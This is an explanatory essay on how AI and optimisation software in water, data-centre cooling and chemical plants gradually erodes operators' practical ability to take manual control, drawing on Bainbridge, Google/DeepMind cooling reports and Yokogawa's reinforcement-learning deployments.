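# How Control Software Gains Functions Until Manual Override Exists in Name Only

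## What manual override is and what makes it usable

Manual override is a person's ability to stop, replace or reverse what control software is doing. It usually takes the form of a switch marked "manual", a stop button, or a page in the operating procedures. An override is nominal if the switch, button or page exists but people could not use it successfully when they needed it.

An override can come to exist in name only without anyone removing it. Engineers install software to advise operators or do one narrow job, then gradually give it more tasks, equipment, data links or authority. This function growth can continue until nobody can run the process without the software. The issue arises with any operational technology, meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in data-centre cooling, chemical and gas plants, electricity grids and buildings.

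### One tank, run four ways

A pump fills a water tank on a hill above a town. The water level has to stay between 2 and 4 metres, because the taps lose pressure below that range and the tank overflows above it. At first an operator reads a gauge and turns the pump up or down by hand. Then the utility fits a simple controller, which compares the level measured by a sensor with a target (the "set point", say 3 metres) and speeds up or slows the pump to close the gap. The operator now chooses the target and no longer adjusts the pump by hand.

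Some years later the utility buys software that uses electricity prices and demand forecasts to recommend tank levels. It recommends filling the tank to 3.8 metres while power is cheap and letting the level fall to 2.4 metres in the evening. The operator decides whether to type in the new set point. This is decision support, in which software recommends an action and a person approves it or carries it out. Finally the utility connects the software to the controller, leaving the pump, the tank and the switch marked "manual" unchanged. The software now writes new set points itself every few minutes. This is direct control, in which software sends commands to the equipment without a person approving each one.

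The parts of such a system are arranged in layers, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes most of them in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. The bottom layer contains sensors, which take measurements, and actuators (valves, switches, motors), which move things. The local controller above them turns a measurement and a set point into a command. Operators watch the process on a screen, where they can also change set points and the controller's own settings. The top layer is the optimiser, which here means software that picks set points to save money. This creates two nested loops, and the outer one sets the target for the inner one. Such loops repeat every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

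Machine learning can be used at any layer. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists typical uses by layer. Some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold a known safe state. The uses listed for higher layers are mostly advisory, such as flagging odd readings, predicting when maintenance is needed and recommending settings. Large language models typically run on the business network, away from the equipment.

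A person can also override at any layer, though the effort varies widely by layer. Rejecting the optimiser's set point takes a keystroke. After switching the controller to manual, the operator has to watch the level and set the pump speed for as long as the trouble lasts. If the screen is down as well, someone has to drive up the hill.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have a standard scale for how much of a decision belongs to the computer. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, who were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and in their version the ten levels run roughly as follows:

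1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. It lists the possible actions.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for that.
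10. It acts and takes no account of the person.

Decision support covers levels 2 to 5, and direct control begins at level 6.

The 2000 paper also split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A label such as "operator approves" describes only the last two, so the automation of the first two can change a good deal while the label stays the same.

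Suppose the tank software sits at level 5. In the first year it makes one recommendation each morning, and the operator checks it against the gauge, the electricity tariff and the weather. Then the software takes over the forecasting, and the screen shows a single figure for expected demand instead of the readings behind it. Later the utility adds eleven more tanks and the chlorine dosing. The software now makes 40 recommendations an hour, which leaves the operator 90 seconds for each, assuming no other work, and someone has added an "accept all" button. The operator still approves every action, as the procedures require.

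Researchers disagree about how useful the scale is. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in process control, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions often fail to match observations. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. The tank example partly supports him, because a fully automatic pump with a good local switch and a practised operator leaves people more control than the "accept all" button does. Although the scale is a fair way to record who has formal authority over an action, it poorly predicts whether a person could take over.

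### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why taking over from an automatic system is hard. It is mainly about process plants, where designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. This left the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which in practice meant watching the automatic system and stepping in when it failed.

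Stepping in takes skill of the hands, and that skill fades. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the process moves there smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have turned back into a beginner, Bainbridge argued, and will be called on precisely when something is wrong with the process and the job needs more skill than usual. (In the same vein, the experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that taking people out of carrying out a task hurt their recovery when the automation failed.)

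Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant when they stop running it by hand. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

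Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from software in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Watching cannot fill the gap either. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank springs a leak, the controller speeds up the pump to keep the level at 3 metres, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the pump is running at full speed and the level starts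 to drop.

An operator who approves a computer's decisions also cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, because the utility installed the optimiser to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its output looks acceptable. Bainbridge objected to having operators merely carry out a computer's instructions, because a device connecting the computer to the valve would be more reliable and the operator gets no practice in thinking.

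Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies of skill, memory and attention, but she did not measure how often takeovers fail. She also noted that the argument applies less where alarms go off all day, because operators there get plenty of practice in their normal work. The problem is worst in the systems that work best, which rarely need anyone to step in and so, by her reasoning, may need the most spending on training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible.

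Forty-two years later, CISA similarly warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) also includes practising manual operation among its five measures, according to the list that WaterISAC, a security information centre for water utilities, sent to its members.

### Six conditions of a usable override

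The working list below organizes the cases in the following sections. It does not come from a standard, though much of it is rearranged from Bainbridge.

| Condition | What has to be true | How it fails at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Someone on shift may take over without first asking. | The night operator must phone a manager, who is asleep. |
| Control path | A person's command reaches the equipment even if the software is faulty. | The "manual" button is on a screen that the crashed software runs. |
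| Awareness | Someone knows that there is a problem and what state the process is in. | The pump makes up for a leak, and the level looks normal. |
| Time | People can notice, diagnose, decide and act before harm occurs. | The tank overflows in ten minutes; finding the stuck valve takes twenty. |
| Skill | The people on shift can run the process themselves. | Nobody has filled the tank by hand for years, and the level swings from overflow to empty. |
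| Bearable cost | The organisation can live with the consequences of taking over. | Manual running needs four people a shift, and the utility employs one. |

An override has to meet all six at the same moment, usually a bad one.

Permission to override depends partly on what operators do in practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was there. Whatever the rules said, those operators had an override, and presumably they maintained their skills by using it. A supplier can also end up holding the permission. CISA advises plant owners to specify in their dealings with suppliers when an AI feature can be turned off, and to keep that decision with the operator. It also recommends that incident plans cover how to bypass or replace the AI, which concerns the control path. Some devices now come with AI built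 in and may need an internet connection to work at all.

On awareness, the same guidance distinguishes software that advises operators from software that acts on the process directly, because direct control can let a problem escalate before operators know about it. An operator who has to type in each set point will see a strange one before it reaches the pump, while software with direct control can send it there before anyone sees it.

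Time is the condition that training can improve least. Engineers can express it as a time margin, the time available before harm minus the time people need to respond. If a process can stay safe without intervention for several minutes, Bainbridge thought, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. Only a reliable automatic response is fast enough for failures that happen within a few seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

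The effort and disruption involved in an override depend on what the person is trying to do. Bainbridge contrasted processes that are simple and cheap to shut down with an aircraft in the air, which the crew must keep flying. The tank falls in between. Stopping the pump for an hour causes little trouble, but finding enough staff to do the software's work for a week is difficult. An overflow can't be reversed. A utility may truthfully report that its staff can stop the pump, yet have no usable way to operate without the software.

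### Falling back to simpler automation, or to people

Once someone switches the software off, a fallback has to run the process, and that can be simpler automation or people. NIST recommends systems that can step down gradually from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and more work for the operators, to manual operation with no automation. CISA asks for failsafes that revert to "traditional automation or manual", which allows a fallback that is still automated.

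If the operator switches off the optimiser, the old controller still holds the tank's level at 3 metres. The electricity bill goes up, but nobody needs to touch the pump, and the operator needs only enough skill to choose a sensible set point. If the operator also switches off the controller, people must watch the gauge day and night, and all six conditions become harder to meet.

A test of the automatic controller is easy to mistake for a test of manual control. An operator who turns the optimiser off once a month and sees the level hold steady has tested the controller, but not whether anyone can still fill the tank by hand. A company that says its staff can "switch to manual" may be referring only to this monthly test.

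Simpler automation can also stop being a fallback. If the utility has since added tanks that share a water main, and only the optimiser coordinates them, the old controllers will each drive their own tank's level towards 3 metres and compete for the same water. This can happen even though the controllers work exactly as they did when the utility installed them, because the system around them has changed.

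## Google's data-centre cooling: from recommendations to direct control

Between 2016 and 2018, Google moved its data-centre cooling through the same last two stages as the tank, from decision support to direct control. Its engineers reported why they stopped having a person carry out each action.

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In a typical large plant, water carries the heat to chillers, which are big refrigerators, and cooling towers release it outdoors. If the towers work harder, the chillers can work less, and the cheapest balance between them changes with the weather, the load and the number of machines running. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that most such plants follow fixed rules. These rules determine which machines run and at what set points, but they handle the balance between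 towers and chillers crudely. AI is therefore usually added to a cooling plant that is already automatic.

### Advice that operators carried out

Google (2016) described the first system, which it built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Engineers trained neural networks on past temperatures, power, pump speeds and set points recorded by thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overheads add 10 percent. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would keep the plant within its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, which puts the system at about level 4 on the ten-level scale.

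Google tried this in a working data centre, switching the recommendations on and off, and reported 40 percent less energy for cooling. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), other researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that Google's result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable. The on-off switching matters more for manual override than the percentage does, because staff could add the software and remove it within a day while the plant kept running.

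### Why Google stopped asking operators to act

Two years later, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly. The operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision". According to Gamble and Gao, the idea for direct control came from the operators, who asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

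The complaint is easy to believe, because the new system chooses actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At one of the plants that Luo and colleagues later controlled with a similar algorithm, each action consisted of 12 settings, so an operator working by hand would have had to consider up to 3,456 values a day. An "approve" button, much like the "accept all" button at the tank, would have let operators supervise the settings without typing them in. Gamble and Gao do not mention considering such a button or say how many hours operators spent on the recommendations.

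Bainbridge would probably have accepted part of this reasoning, since she saw little point in having people merely carry out a computer's instructions. But the operators had also vetted the recommendations, and direct control removed that check.

### The five-minute control cycle

Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that runs partly in the cloud and partly on site:

1. The cloud software takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
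2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence. There are billions of possible actions.
4. It selects the action with the lowest predicted energy use that also meets a list of safety limits, which the operators wrote.
5. It sends the action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits.
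6. The local system carries it out.

Luo and colleagues give the mathematics for their own version. They trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting points and treated disagreement among the ten as a measure of uncertainty. Their software kept an action *a* only if

μ(*a*) + ασ(*a*) ≤ *u*

where μ is the average prediction for, say, a water temperature, σ is the spread of the ten predictions, *u* is the limit and α sets the degree of caution (they used 1). Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2°F. With a spread of 0.5 the action passes, at 44.7. With a spread of 1.1 it comes to 45.3, and the software throws it out even though the average is within the limit.

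Among the remaining actions, the software usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions it instead favoured promising actions with uncertain predictions, to learn from the results. These experiments had to pass the same limits, but when an operator saw an odd setting, it could have been a fault, an efficient choice or a deliberate experiment. Gamble and Gao do not say whether Google's own controller experiments in this way. Learning from the results of one's own actions is the core of reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as a confirmed example without a public primary source. But Luo and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind and Google, call their reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres.

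Both safety checks depend on someone having written down the right limits. Luo and colleagues needed 59 limits on actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Compiling them was hard because a facility manager could easily tell when a given situation was wrong, but could not list every such situation in advance. A person who is still watching the system may therefore notice a problem that passes both checks.

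### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms:

1. Continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety limits.
2. Automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach.
3. Smooth transfer during a failover, to avoid sudden changes.
4. Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site.
5. Constant communication between the cloud software and the equipment.
6. Uncertainty estimation, which removes low-confidence actions.
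7. On-site rules as a backup when the plant leaves AI control.
8. Human override, which is "always available" and takes priority over the AI.

Human override is the only one of these mechanisms that needs a person to step in while the plant is running.

### Higher savings and wider limits

The system improved cooling efficiency over the plant's historical performance by 12 percent at launch and by around 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured this in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, so their result cannot be compared directly with the 40 percent figure from 2016. They attributed the rise to training data, which had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Other factors may have contributed, since savings also grew during the trials by Luo and colleagues, who suggested that extra data, software fixes and autumn weather could all have helped.

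Google had deliberately kept the system within narrow limits, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety. Gamble and Gao wrote that the limits would expand "as the technology matures". Gao also told Trellis in 2018 that the system was live in multiple data centres and that more would follow (*Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*). In this kind of function growth, the software gains more authority and controls more equipment, but its basic task stays the same. Google does not seem to have published how far it later widened the limits.

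The trials by Luo and colleagues illustrate how limits loosen in practice. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. At other times the old rule-based system took actions that the AI was not allowed to take. The team reviewed these cases with Trane, the building-controls company that ran the trials with them, and relaxed the limits. Each change seems sensible, especially where the old system was already doing the same thing. But the pressure was mostly to loosen the limits, because a limit that is too tight shows up as a stalled controller or a lost saving, while one that is too loose may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

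### Testing the claim that override is "always available"

An operator who leaves AI control hands the plant to the on-site rules, so the fallback is simpler automation and not people.

| Condition | Leaving AI control for the on-site rules | Running the cooling by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Operators may leave at any time, according to Gamble and Gao. | They do not discuss it. |
| Control path | Good on paper: the local system executes every command, so it should be able to drop the AI if the cloud fails. | Needs working hand controls at the pumps, chillers and valves. |
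| Awareness | Monitoring catches breaches of the listed limits. A person has to notice a bad action inside them. | Operators must also know the state of a plant they have not been adjusting. |
| Time | The transfer itself needs little human work. | Depends on how fast the server halls heat up; Gamble and Gao give no figure. |
| Skill | Very little, if someone has kept the rules up to date. | They report no drill or incident that would show it. |
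| Bearable cost | Higher electricity use. | Enough trained staff for every shift. |

The best evidence that people can switch this kind of AI control back to rule-based control comes from outside Google's data centres. Luo and colleagues ran their software on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between the AI and rule-based control to compare energy use. The AI saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. The tests also returned the plants to rule-based control dozens of times while people were using the buildings, which is far better evidence than a list of safety features.

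The rules ran these plants by default, and the AI could act only after an operator of the building-management system flipped a switch. Control reverted to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each switch the AI off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume control. The paper does not mention the buildings' own staff having that power, so fewer people may have had it than the word "manual" suggests.

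Awareness looks like the weakest condition. Some of the AI's actions surprised Google's operators, such as producing colder water than normal in winter, and Gao told Trellis that the AI had reduced water flow where conventional thinking called for more. Both actions saved energy, but operators who have repeatedly seen strange settings turn out well have less reason to step in when the next one appears.

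The software can also hide a fault, as Bainbridge warned. In one of the trials by Luo and colleagues, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. A chiller set to 45°F therefore delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly its limit of 45°F. An operator who took over and entered the obvious 45°F would have wasted some energy but done no harm. If the chiller's sensor had instead read too low, entering 45°F would have left the water too warm.

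Any loss of skill is harder to judge, because rules already ran the cooling before the AI did, and there may have been little hand operation to lose. Operators are more likely to lose practice at choosing set points and maintaining the rules. Luo and colleagues had the rules tuned before their trials, which made the comparison with the AI fair and gave the buildings a good fallback. A site that runs on AI all year has less reason to pay for that tuning, even as its equipment ages and its sensors drift.

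Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators left AI control, why, or for how long, and Google does not seem to have published those figures since. There is also no public record of its staff running the cooling by hand, even in a drill. Operators could probably switch from AI control to the on-site rules in 2018, but nobody outside the company can say whether they could run the cooling manually.

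### Cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Google's recent figures do not update its 2018 account. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025, but that average does not show how many sites use AI control or how much that control contributes.

Equinix, which runs data centres for other businesses, has moved in the same direction. It uses reinforcement learning to make small changes to the temperature and humidity of its airflow. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026) reports savings of 900 megawatt-hours a year in Frankfurt and a 10 percent improvement in annual PUE at a Singapore site. Equinix is considering a wider rollout. A gateway checks each action and blocks any that would take the site outside safe limits, but Benitez does not explain how a technician would block an action.

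Google's operators had complained about the effort of carrying out recommendations. At Equinix, the complaint extends to looking at displays. Benitez writes that "dashboards are dead" because workers don't have time to look at them. Automation does save time, and the company points to a severe shortage of skilled staff. But a technician who has stopped looking at the display will not notice a harmful setting that the gateway lets through.

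NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned to start testing a system in July 2026 that predicts the heat of servers and adjusts the cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling plants, describes two years of "AI Virtual Plant Operators" at a site of the drug company Merck. A sales slide in Phaidra's *Prepare your DE Systems for AI Integration* (2023) offers customers an "autopilot" with "no oversight required", but it doesn't show that Merck or anyone else stopped supervising. The company's current range, described in *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*, includes one agent for liquid cooling and another that adjusts a site's power use to suit the electricity grid.

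Cooling software is also gaining links to the computers it helps cool. NVIDIA (2026) describes preset responses to leaks in liquid-cooled data centres. These responses can stop computing jobs, isolate machines, and control power circuits and cooling valves. They follow rules that people configure in advance, without machine learning, but they still make manual response more complicated. Taking the same steps by hand would require coordination between computing staff and building staff, who have traditionally worked separately.

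The consequences of switching the AI off could change most. If AI cuts cooling energy by 30 percent, going back to the old rules raises it by about 43 percent, from 70 units to 100. At Google in 2018 that presumably meant a larger electricity bill. But an August 2026 announcement in Phaidra's *News & announcements* promotes AI cooling control as a way of "maximizing power for compute" in prefabricated data centres. If an operator uses the saved power to run more servers, the site may no longer have enough electricity to run them all and cool them under the old rules. Staff could still switch the AI off, but on a hot day they might have to shut down some servers first.

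## Chemical and gas plants: learned controllers that replace operators' valve adjustments

When Google's cooling software took direct control, fixed rules stayed in place as a fallback. In the best-documented case from the chemical industry, the software replaced operators who were adjusting valves by hand because simpler automation had failed. If that software stops, operators have to adjust the valves by hand again.

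### Manual and automatic mode

A refinery or chemical plant has many control loops like the one on the water tank, for flows, temperatures and pressures as well as levels. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* gives the typical number as 500 to 5,000 per site. A distributed control system (DCS) runs the loops and shows them to operators in a control room.

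An operator can switch each loop between automatic and manual mode. In automatic, the operator chooses the set point and the controller calculates how far to open the valve. In manual, the operator types in the valve opening, say 40 percent, and the valve stays there until somebody changes it, even if the level rises or falls. The command still travels through the DCS, so manual mode doesn't work if the DCS has failed.

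Nearly all of these controllers use the same formula, called PID (proportional-integral-derivative):

*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the valve opening and *e* is the gap between the set point and the measurement. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the loop by choosing the three constants. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, PID struggles when several disturbances arrive together or the set point keeps changing, and operators then have to step in.

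Companies later added model-based optimisers above the PID loops. An optimiser predicts how the whole process will respond and picks set points for many loops at once, usually to run the plant closer to its limits, where it earns more. As at the tank, the simpler loops are the fallback, and plants often used them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites average uptimes of 86 percent in a Shell survey and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants, so the optimisers were off 14 and 23 percent of the time. This downtime lost the owners money, but it kept operators used to working without the optimisers.

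### What time in manual shows and hides

For decades, process plants have recorded how operators use these modes. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* describes two common measures: how often operators change a loop's mode, and how much of the time the loop spends in the mode its designers intended. Engineers use them to find faults. If operators keep taking a loop out of automatic, the loop may be badly tuned or have a sticking valve.

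The share of control loops that operators run in manual seems to have fallen a long way. In 1993 David Ender, who ran a control company, estimated that it was more than 30 percent. Desborough and Miller, of the automation company Honeywell, later classed 36 percent of 26,000 controllers as "open loop", meaning that nothing was automatically correcting the process. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) reported that only 14 percent of loops at 116 sites spent most of their time outside their normal mode.

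These numbers measure different things, however. Nash calls Ender's estimate anecdotal. Desborough and Miller counted a loop as open if it spent more than 30 percent of the sample in manual or with its output stuck at a limit, so a loop could be in automatic most of the time and still count as open. Nash runs Control Station, which sells monitoring software. The 116 sites were its customers, and they probably look after their loops better than most sites do. I would still guess that manual operation has declined, but I can't estimate by how much.

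The figures also leave out much about how people use manual mode. Some loops belong in manual, such as a bypass that operators need only at start-up. Others are nominally in automatic but have little effect. Desborough and Miller found that operators had left up to 30 percent of model-based optimisers inoperative. Operators had also disabled a similar number by narrowing their limits until they could hardly change anything, so these optimisers were overridden but still recorded as on.

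It also matters when operators use manual control. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* describes operators putting loops in manual to get through large disturbances, such as swapping the heaters in an ethylene plant. An hour of that probably exercises more skill than a month of running a quiet loop in manual. A site-wide percentage for manual operation doesn't distinguish these cases or show which operators did the work.

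The industry mostly treats manual operation as waste. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* reports that operators at one plant each switched between automatic and manual about 65 times a day, compared with an average of around 40 at similar plants and a target of 10. Fewer switches mean less stress for operators and usually a steadier process, but also less practice at manual control.

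### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that belonged to JSR until 2022. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The column runs on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, and steam makes up any shortfall. Rain or a change in the feed can disturb the column, which changes its liquid level and can spoil the product.

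At an ENEOS chemical plant, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) reports that the plant had already tried rule-based automation and a model-based optimiser, and that both failed.

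Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told the conference that ENEOS had looked for "a process that still needed frequent operator actions" and had left PID alone where it worked. Chai, who works for Yokogawa, likewise calls processes that people can only run by hand excellent candidates for the company's AI. Automating these jobs makes sense because they are tiring and the results vary with the operator, but they are also the jobs that still give operators daily practice.

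The companies introduced the AI in three steps:

1. **Training on a simulator.** Engineers built a simulator of the column. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tried valve movements on it and received a score for the results. It needed only about 30 rounds of trial and error, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, which a Yokogawa vice president wrote. Engineers then checked its choices against plant data, and retrained it if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit.
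2. **Entering its proposals by hand.** For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings that the AI proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
3. **Direct control.** The AI then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

Google had also moved from advice to direct control, but the Yokkaichi AI works one layer lower than a typical optimiser and sets the openings of two valves itself. Other loops on the column keep running if the AI stops, but no simpler controller had ever managed those two valves successfully.

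The first test of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. The companies had aimed for at least 30 days entirely under AI control, and the run ended when the plant shut down for planned maintenance. The test then resumed and continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, and by the 2026 conference it had been in use for more than four years.

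Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control. The baseline is the steam that operators had used to maintain the column's liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use, and Yokogawa does not give the amount in tonnes. Nearly all the evidence on this column comes from Yokogawa and its customer, and neither describes a trial like that of Luo and colleagues, who alternated daily between AI and the old method. Such a trial would have made the 40 percent figure more convincing, and operators would have run the column by hand every other day.

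### Taking the column back from the AI

Sakura told the conference that operators can stop the AI and return to conventional DCS operation. Plant staff say the same in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. But for these two valves, conventional operation meant a person making an adjustment every 15 minutes, and Control Global mentions no drills or regular practice in making these adjustments.

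According to the staff interviews, operators called a colleague several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, so they evidently left it running each time, and the results suggest they were right to. But operators who have to ask before stopping the AI, or feel they should, do not fully meet the permission condition. The test's target probably made them more reluctant, because stopping the AI early could have spoiled the run.

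Those operators had adjusted the valves by hand until recently, and knew enough to find the AI's movements odd. They have since become comfortable with it, and one interviewee put its reliability at "100%". The staff said that if a new version under development failed, they could go straight back to the current one, so their fallback would be an older version of the AI.

Ignoring shutdowns, four years at 96 rounds a day is about 140,000 rounds of valve adjustments that operators would otherwise have made. An operator hired since 2022 may never have made one. Start-ups after maintenance could provide some practice if operators handle the valves then, but the published accounts don't cover this. Yokogawa presents it as a strength that the AI kept working after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but operators who last ran the column by hand before then have no manual experience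 with the modified plant.

Manual control would also seem more wasteful than it used to. If the AI cut steam use from 100 units to 60, returning to manual control would raise it by two thirds, even if the operators are as good as they were. The staff now want to hold the level within about 2 percent of its target instead of 5. If other parts of the plant come to depend on that steadier level, manual control that was good enough in 2021 may no longer be.

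### Several AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has applied the same algorithm to a larger process at its Fadhili gas plant. Raw natural gas contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An amine solution absorbs these acid gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating more solution cleans the gas more thoroughly but takes more energy.

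Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated AI agents that control this process directly. The company trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, adding sections of the process until they controlled its core. This expansion was planned as part of a single project. The agents work through the existing DCS, which keeps the plant's safety functions in place. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, and Yokogawa reported a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". It gave no baseline for these figures, and its detailed evaluation was still under way.

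Norinao Sato, who heads Yokogawa's business in the Middle East and Africa, says that operators "retain full authority to override or disengage any autonomous function at any time". He was describing the company's AI systems in general, in OGN's *Yokogawa Global CoE drives industrial autonomy across hydrocarbon sector*, and gave no example of an operator doing so. Sato explained that conventional control handles each loop in isolation, while the agents learn how the whole unit behaves. This makes it unclear whether an operator at Fadhili can take back one section while the agents run the rest or must take back everything at once, and neither Sato nor the announcement addresses the question.

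| Condition | ENEOS Materials column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Operators may stop the AI, but some asked first during the test. | Yokogawa says operators have full authority. |
| Control path | Good on paper: the DCS can run without the AI. | Probably similar, since the agents work through the DCS. |
| Awareness | The AI makes valve movements that operators would not have thought of. | Operators have several agents to follow. |
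| Time | Adjustments every 15 minutes suggest a margin of minutes, but nobody has published one. | No published figure. |
| Skill | Strong in early 2022; unknown now. | Unknown. |
| Bearable cost | More steam, and someone's attention every 15 minutes. | More amine, steam and power; the extra work is unknown. |

### Two readings of fewer interventions

Yokogawa counts the drop in manual intervention at Fadhili as a benefit, and it may well be one. Operators at conventional plants intervene hundreds of times in a shift, changing set points, modes, valve openings or limits. If the agents keep the process steadier, operators have fewer problems to correct and more time to think about the rest.

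The same drop could mean that operators are losing the ability to run the process. Both explanations can be true, because a steadier process gives people less to practise on, as Bainbridge warned. An intervention log looks the same whether operators no longer need to step in or no longer can. To find out, someone would have to stop the AI under safe conditions, have an ordinary shift run the unit by hand, and compare the product and energy use with earlier manual operation. Neither company has published such a drill.

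In *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on industrial safety technology from Japan's economy ministry (METI), the power company Kansai Electric worries that automating routine work will erode skills while accident response still depends on veterans. It has started adding explanations of the key judgements to its manuals, alongside the steps. That should help preserve knowledge, but it is a poor substitute for practice in adjusting valves.

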